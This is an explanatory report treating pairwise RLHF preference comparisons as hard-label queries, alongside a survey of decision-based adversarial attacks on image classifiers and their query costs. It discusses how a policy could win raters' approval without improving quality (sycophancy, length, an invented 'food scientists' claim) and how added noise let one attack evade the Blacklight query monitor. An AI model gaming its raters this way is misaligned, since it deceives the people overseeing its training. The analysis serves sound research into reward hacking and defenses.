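# Pairwise preference comparisons as hard-label queries against human judgment

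## What a preference comparison reveals and how it works as a label query

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI models on people's judgments of their output. It suits goals that nobody can write down as a formula, such as giving helpful answers in conversation. The judgment is usually a preference comparison, in which a rater reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Each comparison gives the training process one bit of information, without a score or an explanation.

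Security researchers face a similar restriction when they try to fool an image classifier that returns only its final label. Their attacks still succeed, and mathematicians have worked out how many yes-or-no answers such searches need. If a rater is a comparable source of answers, those results are relevant to how far a model could learn to win its raters' approval without deserving it. How far it could do so depends first on what a single comparison reveals.

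### From two answers to one bit

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the three basic steps of RLHF at textbook length. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect preference comparisons and use them to train a reward model, a second model that predicts which answers raters will prefer. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its answers score highly with the reward model. The language model being trained is called the policy, and it defines a probability distribution over possible answers to each prompt.

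OpenAI's InstructGPT is an early and well documented case. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors, who ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. Each ranking was split into all its possible pairs, giving 6 comparisons for four answers and 36 for nine. With 33,000 training prompts, that makes roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million comparisons. These carry less information than their number suggests, because comparisons from the same ranking overlap. Nine answers can be ordered in 362,880 ways, so the 36 comparisons from one ranking carry at most about 18.5 bits in total. Ouyang and colleagues ran into this problem when they shuffled the pairs together as if they were unrelated, and the reward model overfitted after a single pass.

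Raters often give more than one bit, and developers discard the rest. Lambert describes a common five-point scale that runs from strongly preferring one answer to strongly preferring the other, with a tie in the middle. Some early projects used an eight-point scale, which rules out ties, but still reduced the result to a binary signal before training the reward model. The winning answer is only better than the alternatives shown, and all the answers may be wrong. They can also be very similar, because developers like to draw them from the current model or a closely related one. AI judges now supply part of this data, though Lambert reports that frontier labs still treat human preference data as a competitive moat.

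The standard bridge from bits to scores is the Bradley–Terry model. It assigns every answer a hidden score r and sets the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B at

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic function σ rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half at z = 0. Two answers with equal scores therefore each win half the time, while an answer that leads by 1 wins about 73% of the time and one that leads by 3 wins about 95%. Only the difference matters, so adding ten to every score changes nothing. To fit a reward model, developers look for scores that make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising the average of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). The hidden score is whatever the raters' choices follow, and the formula doesn't require that to be quality.

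### Attacks sorted by what the attacker has to work with

An adversarial example is an input altered, usually very slightly, so that a classifier mislabels it. *A Review of Adversarial Attack and Defense for Classification Methods* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) shows two photographs of a bagel that look identical to people, but a neural network labels one of them a piano. An attack is targeted if it has to produce a specific label chosen in advance, such as "piano", and untargeted if any wrong label will do.

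Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, sort adversarial attacks by the information they use. Gradient-based attacks require the model's parameters, which the attacker uses to compute the gradient of the network's error with respect to the pixels. This gradient gives the direction in which the error rises fastest, and how steeply it rises, so the attacker changes the image in that direction. Score-based attacks use only the scores that the classifier reports for each class. The attacker makes many small changes to the image and estimates the gradient from how the scores change. In a transfer-based attack, the attacker trains a substitute model, uses its gradient to make an image that fools it, and tries that image on the target. This works because adversarial examples often carry over from one model to another. Hard-label attacks, also called decision-based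 attacks, use only the target's final label. The Boundary Attack, which Brendel and colleagues introduced, was the first hard-label attack to work effectively on deep networks and natural photographs.

Nobody can compute the gradient of a person's judgment, and a score-based search would need raters to grade answers on a steady numerical scale. Some projects do collect ratings, but Lambert gives rankings as the common basis for training. That leaves hard labels and substitutes, and RLHF uses both. The preference comparisons serve as hard-label queries, where a query is one question put to a rater or a classifier, together with its answer. The reward model is a substitute for the raters, and the developers own its parameters. Brendel and colleagues mention an earlier attack with much the same structure, in which the attacker invents inputs, collects the target's labels for them, and trains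 a substitute on the result. RLHF is therefore most like a pure hard-label attack when someone asks a rater a question, and less like one once a reward model takes the rater's place.

### A fixed reference answer makes the rater a classifier

A rater compares two answers, whereas a classifier takes one input, but the two kinds of query match if the prompt and one of the answers, y₀, stay fixed. Each query then has the form "is y better than y₀?", and the rater sorts all possible answers into those that beat y₀ and those that do not. In search theory terms, the rater is then a label oracle, a source that reports which side of a fixed boundary an input lies on. The decision boundary is the set of answers that tie with y₀, where r(y) = r(y₀).

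A comparison by a rater who never errs corresponds exactly to a hard-label query. *PopSkipJump* (Simon-Gabriel, Sheikh and Krause, 2021) describes a classifier under attack by a single function b(x), the score of the image's original class minus the highest score of any other class. The label flips where b(x) = 0. A rater comparing answers y and y₀ can be described the same way, with b(y) = r(y) − r(y₀), where r is the rater's score for an answer. The classifier's margin is the difference between two scores for one image, while the rater's is the difference between the scores of two answers. A Bradley–Terry rater prefers y with probability σ(b(y)), which crosses one half at the boundary.

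In an invented example, the prompt is "How long should I boil an egg for a runny yolk?" and the reference answer is "About six minutes", which has a hidden score of 2.0.

| Variant | Hidden score | Error-free label | Chance of beating the reference (Bradley–Terry) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Six minutes, which food scientists have found to be ideal." | 3.1 | beats it | 75% |
| "Six minutes from a full boil, then straight into cold water." | 2.6 | beats it | 65% |
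| "About six minutes. I hope that helps!" | 1.9 | loses | 48% |
| "Twelve minutes, then straight into cold water." | −0.8 | loses | 6% |
| "Twelve minutes." | −1.0 | loses | 5% |

Someone who sees only the labels can place the boundary somewhere between the friendly sign-off and the cold water, but cannot rank the two winners, or the three losers, among themselves.

Developers use the same design to compare whole models. Ouyang and colleagues measured how often raters preferred each model's answers to those of one fixed baseline model. That frequency estimates the win rate, the probability that raters prefer a policy's answer to the competing answer. They picked the baseline because its performance was near the middle of the field. This choice makes sense in the label-oracle picture because every model would almost always beat a very weak baseline, so the results would hardly separate them.

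### What the free choice of both answers adds

Both twelve-minute answers in the table lose to the reference, so a search that started from "Twelve minutes" and tried adding the cold water would get the same label before and after. The labels would not show that the addition helped. A rater who makes no mistakes, comparing the two answers directly, would prefer the one with the cold water. That one query gives the sign of the change, even though both answers are far from the boundary.

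The general argument applies only in a space where small steps make sense. Let y be a point in this space, u a direction and δ a small step length. Comparing y + δu with y gives the sign of r(y + δu) − r(y). For small enough δ, this is the sign of the slope of r in direction u, provided the slope is not zero. The gradient of r therefore makes an acute angle with u if y + δu is preferred and an obtuse angle if y is preferred. Each answer rules out half of the possible gradient directions, wherever y lies.

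A query against the fixed reference gives the sign of r(y + δu) − r(y₀) instead. If y scores so far below the reference that no small step can close the gap, the answer is "loses" for every direction u, and the query doesn't help choose a direction. A search with only a label oracle must therefore find the decision boundary first and then stay close to it.

A comparison oracle reports which of any two inputs has the higher hidden value. It can serve as a label oracle because the searcher can keep one input fixed. The reverse does not generally hold, because labels against a fixed answer y₀ put two other answers in order only when those answers fall on opposite sides of the boundary.

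Rater errors reduce this contrast but don't remove it. With Bradley–Terry raters, the plain twelve-minute answer beats the reference 4.7% of the time and the one with cold water 5.7%, so in principle an experimenter could tell them apart by counting wins over enough comparisons with the reference. When the two are compared directly, the one with cold water wins 55% of the time, whereas two equally good answers would each win 50%. At these rates, using the reference takes about twenty times as many comparisons to reach the same confidence.

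*Near-Optimal Smooth Convex Optimization with a Comparison Oracle* (Richtárik and Mahran, 2026) defines the oracle in its ideal form. The searcher submits any two points in a d-dimensional space, where d is the number of independent ways a point can vary, and receives one bit that records whether the function is at least as large at one point as at the other. The searcher can use all earlier answers to choose each pair.

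Preference training falls short of this ideal in two ways. First, answers are strings of words, so there is no arbitrarily small step from one to another. Such steps exist only in a numerical description, such as the model's parameters. Second, developers normally sample answers from the policy and compare those, rather than constructing pairs to test a direction. Ordinary preference data is still closer to a comparison oracle than to a label oracle, because both answers vary from query to query, but the choice of which answers to compare is partly random.

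### The size of an improvement

If raters make no mistakes, replacing every hidden score r with φ(r), where φ is any strictly increasing function, changes no comparison. This is because φ(r(A)) exceeds φ(r(B)) whenever r(A) exceeds r(B). In the egg example, replacing each score s with e^s widens the gap between the two winning variants from 0.5 to 8.7 and narrows the gap between the two twelve-minute answers from 0.2 to less than 0.1. All fifteen comparisons among the six answers, including the reference, still have the same outcome.

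Comparisons can likewise determine at most the gradient's direction, not its length. Richtárik and Mahran point out that multiplying a function by a positive constant rescales the gradient but leaves every comparison unchanged. A search therefore has to choose its step lengths another way, for instance by comparing several points along the same line.

Comparisons don't record how much better one answer is than another, which is a handicap for a developer who wants the best model overall. Suppose a model cannot tell three prompts apart beforehand and has to use one strategy for all of them. Strategy A does slightly better on two of the prompts, and strategy B does far better on the third. B has the higher total score, but the comparisons favour A by two to one, and collecting more of them will not help. In *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025) prove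 a theorem about this problem by treating prompts as voters and strategies as candidates. Even with unlimited, error-free comparisons, for any pretrained model and any training algorithm there is some way of scoring answers under which the best reachable model beats the trained one by a factor that grows at least with the square root of the number of strategies. They suspect that preference data undervalues careful reasoning with a lot of backtracking, because it looks unnecessary on most problems. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) contains a similar impossibility result for picking the best of a given set of models, because purely ordinal data does not record how to weigh a gain on one prompt against a loss on another.

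None of this much hinders a search whose only goal is to find a response that wins comparisons. On a single prompt with error-free raters, winning depends only on how the responses rank, and comparisons reveal that ranking.

Rater error can make it possible to recover the size of the reward gap between two answers. If raters follow the Bradley–Terry model, they choose the better answer about 62% of the time when the gap is 0.5 and 55% when it is 0.2, so we can estimate the gap from the frequencies over many repetitions. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) proved in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that, given unlimited data, comparisons with this type of noise determine the underlying reward more precisely than noiseless ones do. They also warn that the result depends heavily on the exact form of the noise. If a rater errs on one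 comparison in ten regardless of difficulty, they pick the better answer 90% of the time for every gap, and we can't infer the gap's size from the frequencies.

Zhao and colleagues also found that their impossibility result still holds under one version of Bradley–Terry noise, so rater error does not always remove the impossibility. A reward model produces scores with definite gaps between them, but those gaps depend on an assumption about how raters err that no single comparison can confirm.

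### Preferred, better, and exploited

Exploitation means raising the hidden score that raters' choices follow, and so the chance of being preferred, without improving the quality that developers care about and the comparison is meant to measure. In the egg example, the advice about cold water raises both the score and the quality, since cold water stops the yolk from cooking further. The remark about food scientists raises only the score if no such finding exists. Both variants beat the reference, so they get the same label.

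Attacks on images avoid this ambiguity by allowing the attacker to change the picture only slightly, so a bagel remains a bagel and a new label has to be a mistake. Without this condition, a changed label is weak evidence of a mistake. Brendel and colleagues note that they call an input "adversarial" if it meets the attacker's criterion, so the classifier isn't necessarily wrong and its decision may make perfect sense to a human. RLHF has no comparable requirement that a policy's answers stay equally good during training. The policy may cross a rater's decision boundary by writing a better answer, which RLHF is meant to encourage.

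InstructGPT suggests that this happens often. Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to those of GPT-3, the model it was built from, 85% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues also found that on tasks where the answer should stick to a given text, InstructGPT models made up information in 21% of cases, against 41% for GPT-3. On a benchmark of truthfulness, the InstructGPT models gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. Human judges supplied these measurements too, which limits the evidence, although "did the answer invent something?" is a narrower question than "which do you prefer?" and probably harder to game.

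The two quantities also diverge in known ways. Lambert lists sycophancy (agreeing with the user's stated beliefs, or flattering them, at the expense of truth), length, formatting habits, and the undue weight that raters give to the opening of an answer. A search that gets one bit per query can exploit any of these without prior knowledge of them, because it only has to try a change that wins the comparison.

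Two of the papers behind the theory explicitly mention people. In *Query Complexity of Derivative-Free Optimization*, Jamieson, Nowak and Recht (2012) designed a search that uses only comparisons, and named paired comparisons from human subjects as an application. Their examples are fitting prescription lenses and hearing aids, where the specialist changes a setting and asks "better or worse?" An eye test is a comparison-oracle search on a person, and it is harmless because the patient's impression of seeing better is close to what the optician wants to improve. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues wrote about attacks. They said that hard-label attacks can target anything that can be queried often enough, "in principle, even humans", and counted noisy human answers among the cases their attack should handle. They tested it on image classifiers.

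## How hard-label attacks find a direction from yes-or-no answers

A hard-label attack has to infer the distance and direction of the decision boundary from the answers to many queries, because a single label shows neither. In 2017, this took over a million queries per image when the attacker wanted the smallest possible change. By 2026, attackers who accepted a larger but still small change often needed only a few dozen. Some of the improvement came from extracting more information from each answer, and some from better guesses about where to search.

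### The Boundary Attack

Brendel and colleagues' Boundary Attack starts from an image that already gets a wrong label, however little it resembles the original, and moves it towards the original for as long as the wrong label holds. Most other attacks start from the original image and look for a small change that fools the classifier. To find a starting image for an untargeted attack, Brendel and colleagues pick every colour value at random, and try again if the classifier gives the result the same label as the original image. For a targeted attack, they use any image that the classifier already puts in the target class.

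Each round of the attack then goes as follows:

1. Move the current image a short distance in a random direction, and correct the result so that it is exactly as far from the original as before. The image has now moved sideways, over the surface of a sphere centred on the original.
2. Query the classifier. If the original label has come back, discard the move and start the round again.
3. If the label is still wrong, take a small step straight towards the original and query again. Keep the new image if the label is still wrong.

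The attack adjusts both step lengths according to how often the steps succeed. A small enough patch of a smooth boundary is nearly flat, so a random sideways move from a point on it keeps the wrong label about half the time. If far fewer than half of the sideways moves succeed, the boundary must curve noticeably within the length of one step, so the attack shortens the step. If half or more succeed, it lengthens the step. The attack uses a similar rule for the step towards the original, which usually has to shrink as the image gets closer. The attack has converged once that step is close to zero.

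The Boundary Attack makes random moves and uses the labels only to choose which ones to keep. Because it never estimates a direction, it needs a great many moves. Brendel and colleagues counted the forward and backward passes that different attacks needed to fool ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier. A forward pass runs the network once on one image, which is all that a query involves, and a backward pass computes a gradient. DeepFool, a gradient-based attack, took about 7 forward passes and 37 backward passes, while the Boundary Attack took about 1.2 million forward passes and no backward passes.

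In return, the Boundary Attack found changes about as small as the gradient-based attacks did. Size here is the mean squared change per colour value, and each figure is the median over 250 images. On ResNet-50, the Boundary Attack reached 1.0 × 10⁻⁷, compared with 7.5 × 10⁻⁸ for DeepFool and 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ for the Carlini–Wagner attack, a slower gradient-based method that used 16,000 passes of each kind. With brightness running from 0 to 1, 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ means a typical change of about 0.0003, less than a tenth of one level on the usual 256-level scale.

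Many of the 1.2 million queries shrank the perturbation by amounts too small for anyone to see. In one targeted example, the attack started from an image of a Dalmatian. After about 10,000 queries, the image looked like a tiger cat with no trace of the dog, but the classifier still labelled it a Dalmatian. The attack's random path also had little effect on the result. Ten runs on one image ended in only two different solutions, with perturbations of similar size.

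### HopSkipJump and the use of rejected moves

The Boundary Attack discards every sideways move that restores the original label, but these moves carry information. If moving in direction u restores the original label, then u points at least slightly towards that label's side of the boundary, and the opposite direction points slightly away from it. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) uses these failed moves as well as the successful ones.

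A round of HopSkipJump begins with a binary search along the line between the current mislabelled image and the original. The attack queries the midpoint, keeps the half in which the label changes, and repeats. Each query halves the remaining segment, so about 26 queries reach the precision that Chen and colleagues require on a typical photograph. The result is a point x almost exactly on the boundary.

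The attack then estimates which way the boundary faces. It draws B random directions u₁, …, u_B of equal length and queries the image x + δu for each of them, where δ is small. The answer φ is +1 if the label is wrong and −1 if it is right. The estimate is the average

(1/B) × (φ₁u₁ + φ₂u₂ + … + φ_B u_B).

Each random direction is the sum of two parts, one along the true gradient and one at right angles to it. The gradient is of the classifier's margin in favour of a wrong label, so it points perpendicular to the boundary, into the mislabelled region. On a flat boundary, the answer is +1 when the first part points along the gradient and −1 when it points against it. Multiplying the direction by the answer therefore makes the first part always point along the gradient, so these contributions add up. The second part is unrelated to the answer, so it tends to cancel out over many queries. Chen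 and colleagues proved that, for a smooth enough margin, the direction of the expected estimate approaches the gradient's direction as δ shrinks to zero.

Finally, the attack steps along the estimated direction, away from the boundary. In round t, it first tries a step equal to the image's distance from the original divided by √t, then halves the step if necessary until the label is wrong. The next round's binary search moves the image back towards the original, usually to a closer point than the previous search found.

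The binary search keeps the attack close to the boundary, where the labels still depend on the direction. An attacker with an error-free comparison oracle could skip the search and use the same averaging at any point.

Chen and colleagues tested both attacks against ResNet-50 on 100 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes. The table gives the median distance between the altered image and the original, measured as the square root of the sum of squared changes to all colour values.

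| Queries | Boundary Attack, untargeted | HopSkipJump, untargeted | Boundary Attack, targeted | HopSkipJump, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 36.86 | 9.75 | 87.49 | 71.99 |
| 5,000 | 31.95 | 2.30 | 82.91 | 38.79 |
| 20,000 | 2.71 | 0.84 | 40.92 | 10.95 |

For images of this size, a distance of 36.86 means a typical change of about 24 brightness levels out of 255, and 0.84 means about half a level. In both columns, HopSkipJump reached smaller distances with 5,000 queries than the Boundary Attack did with 20,000. Targeted attacks remained much harder. The Carlini–Wagner attack, which has full access to the network, reached 0.96 on the targeted task, and HopSkipJump was still far above that after 25,000 queries. HopSkipJump reached 0.96 only on the untargeted task, after 10,000 to 15,000 queries.

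### How inaccurate the direction can be

Researchers usually measure the quality of an estimated direction by C, the cosine of its angle to the true gradient. C is 1 when the two directions coincide and 0 when they are at right angles. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues derived a general formula for the number of queries needed to reach a given cosine, to find out how many more an attack needs when some answers are wrong. The error-free case can be worked out by hand.

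Suppose that every component of a random direction follows a standard normal distribution. With error-free labels, each query adds to the estimate, on average, the mean absolute value of such a component along the gradient, which is √(2/π), or about 0.80. After n queries the useful part has grown to about 0.80n. Each of the other d − 1 components is a sum of n random terms that are as often negative as positive, so it only grows to about √n. Together these components have length √(n(d − 1)). The cosine is the useful part divided by the length of the whole:

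C ≈ 0.80n / √((0.80n)² + n(d − 1)).

Solving for n gives

n ≈ (π/2)(d − 1) × C² / (1 − C²).

A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has three colour values per pixel, so d = 150,528. The formula then gives the following numbers of queries for a single estimate.

| Cosine with the true gradient | Angle | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 89° | about 95 |
| 0.1 | 84° | about 2,400 |
| 0.5 | 60° | about 79,000 |
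| 0.9 | 26° | about 1 million |

HopSkipJump draws 100 directions in its first round, and the resulting estimate has a cosine of about 0.02 with the true gradient. That is just over one degree from perpendicular, where the estimate would be useless, but the attack still makes good progress.

To see why, suppose the boundary is flat, the original is 1 unit from it, and the current image is on the boundary, 40 units from the original. Nearly all of those 40 units run parallel to the boundary, so the attack could in principle eliminate almost all of them. A step of 40 units with a cosine of 0.02 moves the image only 0.8 units out from the boundary. The rest of the step goes sideways, almost at right angles to the line back to the original, because a random direction in 150,528 dimensions is nearly perpendicular to any given line. The image is now about 57 units from the original. Measured at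 right angles to the boundary, it is 1.8 units above the original, and the boundary is 1 unit above. The line from the original to the image therefore crosses the boundary at 1/1.8 of its length, so fewer than 130 queries have reduced the distance from 40 units to about 31.

A very poor estimate of the direction is enough when the original image lies close to the boundary compared with the distance still to cover. On a flat boundary, any direction with a positive cosine helps if the step is short enough, unless the image has already reached the nearest point. The gains shrink as the image approaches that point because less sideways distance remains. Chen and colleagues therefore draw more directions in later rounds, 100√t in round t. On ImageNet, the attack had not converged after 25,000 queries.

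### Searching for the nearest boundary

Another family of attacks, called ray search, uses straight rays drawn from the original image. For a ray in direction θ, f(θ) is the distance at which the label first becomes wrong, and the best attack is the direction with the smallest f(θ). *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes this approach and its history.

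Measuring f(θ) exactly takes a whole binary search, but once it is known, a single query can check whether a second direction is better. The attacker queries the image at the same distance along the second ray. A wrong label means that this ray has already crossed the boundary, so its boundary is at least as near. A correct label suggests that its boundary is further out. The Sign-OPT attack uses this comparison to find the sign of a slope with one query, then averages random directions much as HopSkipJump does.

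This turns a label oracle into a comparison oracle. The hidden value it compares is the distance to the boundary, not the classifier's score.

RayS, an attack from 2020, simplifies the search by moving every colour value up or down by the same amount. This makes sense when the attacker has to keep the largest change to any colour value below a limit, since using the full allowance everywhere has the most effect. A direction is then a list of plus and minus signs. RayS starts with all plus signs and flips them in blocks, beginning with half the list at a time, then a quarter, then an eighth. It keeps a flip if the boundary is nearer in the new direction, and it measures the distance in each promising direction by binary search, which takes about 10 queries.

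Most of that precision is wasted if the attacker only wants to know which of two directions is better. Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2024), in *ADBA*, replaced the two measurements with one shared guess, which they call an approximation decision boundary. The attack flips one block to get a first candidate direction and the neighbouring block to get a second. It queries both candidates at the same distance r, starting with the value for the current best direction:

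- If neither gets a wrong label, neither is an improvement, and the current best stays.
- If only one gets a wrong label, its boundary is nearer, and it becomes the new best with r as its approximate distance.
- If both do, the attack reduces r and queries both again, moving r down or up until the two answers differ.

The attack needs four queries per round on average if r is the median of the possible boundary distances and the two candidates are independent. Each candidate then has an even chance of getting a wrong label at r, so the two answers differ half the time, and the attack needs an average of two attempts with two queries each. In experiments on six classifiers, Wang and colleagues found that the version using an estimated median took between 3.4 and 3.9 queries per round, while a version that halved the remaining interval took between 4.3 and 4.8. Asking a rater which of two changes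 is better takes one query.

The savings are visible in the total query counts. Wang and colleagues attacked ResNet-50 on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, allowing up to 10,000 queries per image and a change of at most 0.05 in any colour value, or about 13 levels out of 255.

| Attack | Success rate | Average queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 12.7% | 1,220 | 401 |
| RayS | 98.8% | 1,244 | 721 |
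| ADBA, interval halving | 97.9% | 769 | 339 |
| ADBA, estimated median | 99.3% | 686 | 273 |

The averages evidently leave out failures, since HopSkipJump failed on most images after using up its 10,000 queries. Its average of 1,220 queries therefore covers only the easy cases, and the success rates are the fairer comparison. Researchers still use these attacks as tests. *Black-Box Adversarial Example Attacks on Machine Learning based Election Systems* (2026) tried RayS, ADBA and SurFree, which treats the boundary as a flat surface and uses plane geometry to find it.

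### Attacks from December 2025 onwards

Sign-OPT estimates a new direction at each step without using its earlier estimates. Xu and colleagues added momentum, a standard technique in numerical optimisation. Their attack, ARS-OPT, combines a running total of its earlier updates with the current direction to predict where the search is heading. It then queries the classifier at the predicted point, so earlier answers continue to influence new steps. They proved that if f is smooth and convex, the gap between an idealised version and the best direction shrinks in proportion to 1/T² after T rounds, compared with (ln T)/T for Sign-OPT. Real classifiers may not meet that condition. A second attack, PARS-OPT, also tries directions taken from the gradients of substitute models.

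On 1,000 ImageNet photographs and a newer type of classifier, the Swin Transformer, the average distances were as follows.

| Attack | Untargeted, 2,000 queries | Untargeted, 10,000 queries | Targeted, 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 45.86 | 10.64 | 12.75 |
| Sign-OPT | 53.40 | 9.90 | 19.95 |
| ARS-OPT | 41.91 | 7.21 | 6.96 |
| PARS-OPT, two substitutes | 12.73 | 3.23 | 6.90 |

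Momentum helped most on the targeted task and did not always help elsewhere. On Inception-v4, an older network, ARS-OPT did slightly worse than Sign-OPT after 10,000 untargeted queries (9.30 against 8.79, where lower is better).

Xu and colleagues also report success rates against CLIP, a model that matches images with text. They counted an attack as successful if the typical change stayed below about 8 brightness levels. Between 2,000 and 10,000 queries, ARS-OPT's success rate rose from 16.2% to 30.7%, while Sign-OPT's rose from 15.2% to 19.4%. The rate for PARS-OPT with two substitutes rose from 48.7% to 78.8%. Most of its lead came from the substitutes, and it was already well ahead after 2,000 queries.

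In January 2026, Liu, Zhang and colleagues improved on the block-flipping of RayS and ADBA in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*. Their attack, DPAttack, builds its first direction from the frequencies in the original image (how much of the picture is broad shading and how much is fine detail) instead of starting with all plus signs. This step takes no queries. The resulting pattern contains runs of neighbouring colour values with the same sign. The second stage, pattern-driven optimization, flips whole runs or groups of runs, whereas RayS and ADBA cut the image into equal blocks that often split a run. For an ImageNet photograph, this reduces the number of units to flip from about 150,000 to between 6,000 and 20,000.

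On 200 ImageNet photographs with ResNet-50 and the same limit of 0.05, the success rates were:

| Maximum queries | HopSkipJump | RayS | ADBA | DPAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6.0% | 16.5% | 22.5% | 55.0% |
| 100 | 15.0% | 25.0% | 49.5% | 66.0% |
| 1,000 | 20.5% | 89.5% | 93.5% | 97.5% |
| 3,000 | 23.0% | 97.5% | 99.0% | 100.0% |

DPAttack was allowed up to 3,000 queries but used 180 on average, with a median of 39. The classifier's answers explain only part of this success. A version with a fixed pattern size fooled the classifier on 20.5% of the images within five queries, which is far too few to learn much about a boundary in 150,000 dimensions, so the first guess on those images must already have been nearly good enough.

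Liu and colleagues also help explain why flipping signs works. They proved that, if RayS picks its blocks well enough, its final direction comes close to the sign of the gradient at every colour value. The fast gradient sign method, one of the simplest gradient-based attacks, uses those signs as its direction. A partial match can be enough, since in experiments they cite, attacks that got the signs right for the largest 20% to 30% of the gradient's components succeeded more than 70% of the time.

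For targeted attacks, finding any workable direction can be the main difficulty. In *GuidedRay*, Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026) built directions from the signs of the difference between the original image and another image. On ImageNet, 10% of these directions reached the target class when the other image belonged to that class, compared with 0.5% when it was chosen without regard to the target. Their attack generates varied directions from target-class images, checks each with one query, and starts ray search from the first that succeeds. It had the highest success rate of the six attacks they compared at every query limit they tested, from 500 to 5,000.

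All these attacks depend on changing an input in tiny steps. *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2026) moves the search from pixels to a latent space, a learned numerical description of images. A comparable search over written answers would need a similar description of text.

The fall from 1.2 million queries to 39 overstates the progress, because the Boundary Attack kept shrinking its change until it converged, while DPAttack stopped at 0.05. Still, attacks do need fewer queries than they used to. In *Back in Black*, Mahmood and Rathbun (2021) surveyed 20 attacks and noted that SurFree could already make an adversarial example with 500 queries or fewer.

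### Does hiding the scores protect a judge?

Because attackers can use gradients and scores, an obvious defence is to hide them. Defensive distillation was a well-known attempt to hide gradients. Developers train one network with its output probabilities softened by a factor T, called the temperature. They then train a second network of the same design on the first one's softened outputs, and use this second network without the softening. The inputs to its probability calculation are then T times larger than in training, which pushes the probabilities almost exactly to 0 or 1. Small changes to the network's input no longer measurably change these probabilities, so the gradient is almost zero.

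Distillation seemed to work at first, cutting the success rate of gradient-based attacks from nearly 100% to 0.5%. Other researchers then took gradients from the model's outputs before they were converted to probabilities, and the success rate returned to almost 100%. Distillation had hidden the slope but left the decision boundary close to the original images.

Brendel and colleagues reached the same conclusion with labels alone. The fast gradient sign method failed completely on two distilled networks, but the Boundary Attack worked on both. On MNIST (handwritten digits), distillation raised the median squared change the attack made to an image only from 0.0036 to 0.0042. On CIFAR-10 (small photographs), the change rose from 5.6 to 13 millionths, which was still about half of what the fast gradient sign method had needed on the undefended network. Chen and colleagues repeated the test with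 HopSkipJump, which fooled a distilled digit classifier 86% of the time with 1,000 queries and 99% with 50,000.

Distillation hides a model's gradients, and withholding its confidence scores hides more. Brendel and colleagues also tested their attack without scores on a commercial service that recognises brands and celebrities. The service reported confidence scores, but the attack used only the name it returned. The attack succeeded on selected images, though it usually needed larger changes than on ImageNet classifiers, and some of these changes left slightly noticeable noise. Liu and colleagues later tried DPAttack on four commercial image-labelling services. With the usual limit of 0.05, it succeeded on 75% to 100% of images, with a median of 21 to 23 queries.

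Changing the classifier itself helped more. In adversarial training, developers train a network on adversarial examples with their correct labels, which tends to push the boundary away from real images. Against a digit classifier trained this way, HopSkipJump succeeded only 11% of the time after 50,000 queries, compared with 99% against the distilled classifier at the same limit on the size of the change. A gradient-based attack with full access succeeded 7.4% of the time.

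A defender can also monitor queries, since these searches submit many nearly identical inputs. A defence called Blacklight looks for clusters of such inputs. In Liu and colleagues' test, it detected RayS, ADBA and HopSkipJump on every image. But when they added random noise to DPAttack's queries, Blacklight never detected the attack, which still fooled the classifier on 43% of images within 100 queries.

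Withholding scores therefore doesn't protect a judge the way adversarial training does. If changes that don't affect quality can move an answer across the boundary, a search can find them from verdicts alone. Withholding scores only increases the number of queries needed, and how much that matters depends on who is judging. An AI judge can easily give a million verdicts. A person who needs one minute per comparison would take 20,000 hours to answer the Boundary Attack's 1.2 million queries, and about 40 minutes to answer 39. The 39-query figure relies on knowledge of photographs that has no obvious counterpart for written answers. It also relies on a classifier that always gives the same label to the same image, whereas people's judgments vary.

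## How many comparisons a search needs when every answer is correct

This section starts with a rater who never errs, though real people's judgments vary. For such a rater, mathematicians now know how the number of comparisons needed grows with the difficulty of the search, up to logarithmic factors. Comparisons are nearly as useful as exact scores, and both are far less useful than gradients.

### The problem and its accuracy measure

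Optimisation papers minimise a function f. Here f is the hidden score with its sign reversed, so lower is better. The search can set a point's d coordinates to any real numbers, and each comparison shows which of two points has the lower f. Assuming that f is convex and smooth makes the problem manageable. Convex means that the graph of f never rises above the straight line between any two points on it, so a point with no way downhill is a lowest point. Smooth means that the gradient of f changes by at most L for each unit of distance.

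The search starts within a distance R of a lowest point and has to end with f within ε of its lowest value. Researchers combine these quantities into one measure of accuracy,

A = LR²/ε.

Smoothness limits the starting gap to at most LR²/2, so A = 100 means reducing the gap to at most 2% of its largest possible starting value. Doubling every score doubles both L and the tolerance ε, so A doesn't change, and neither do the comparisons.

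### A gradient direction by repeated halving

Zhang and Li (2024) showed in *Comparisons Are All You Need for Optimizing Smooth Functions* how to find the gradient's direction to any accuracy. Their routine first increases each coordinate slightly and compares the result with the original point to get the sign of each slope. It then finds the steepest coordinate with a knockout tournament. In each match, it moves one coordinate uphill and another downhill by the same amount, then compares the result with the original point to see which slope is steeper.

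The last stage measures each of the other slopes as a fraction of the steepest. The routine nudges one coordinate uphill and the steepest coordinate downhill by half as much. If f rises, the fraction is above one half. Each further comparison halves the range in which the fraction could lie.

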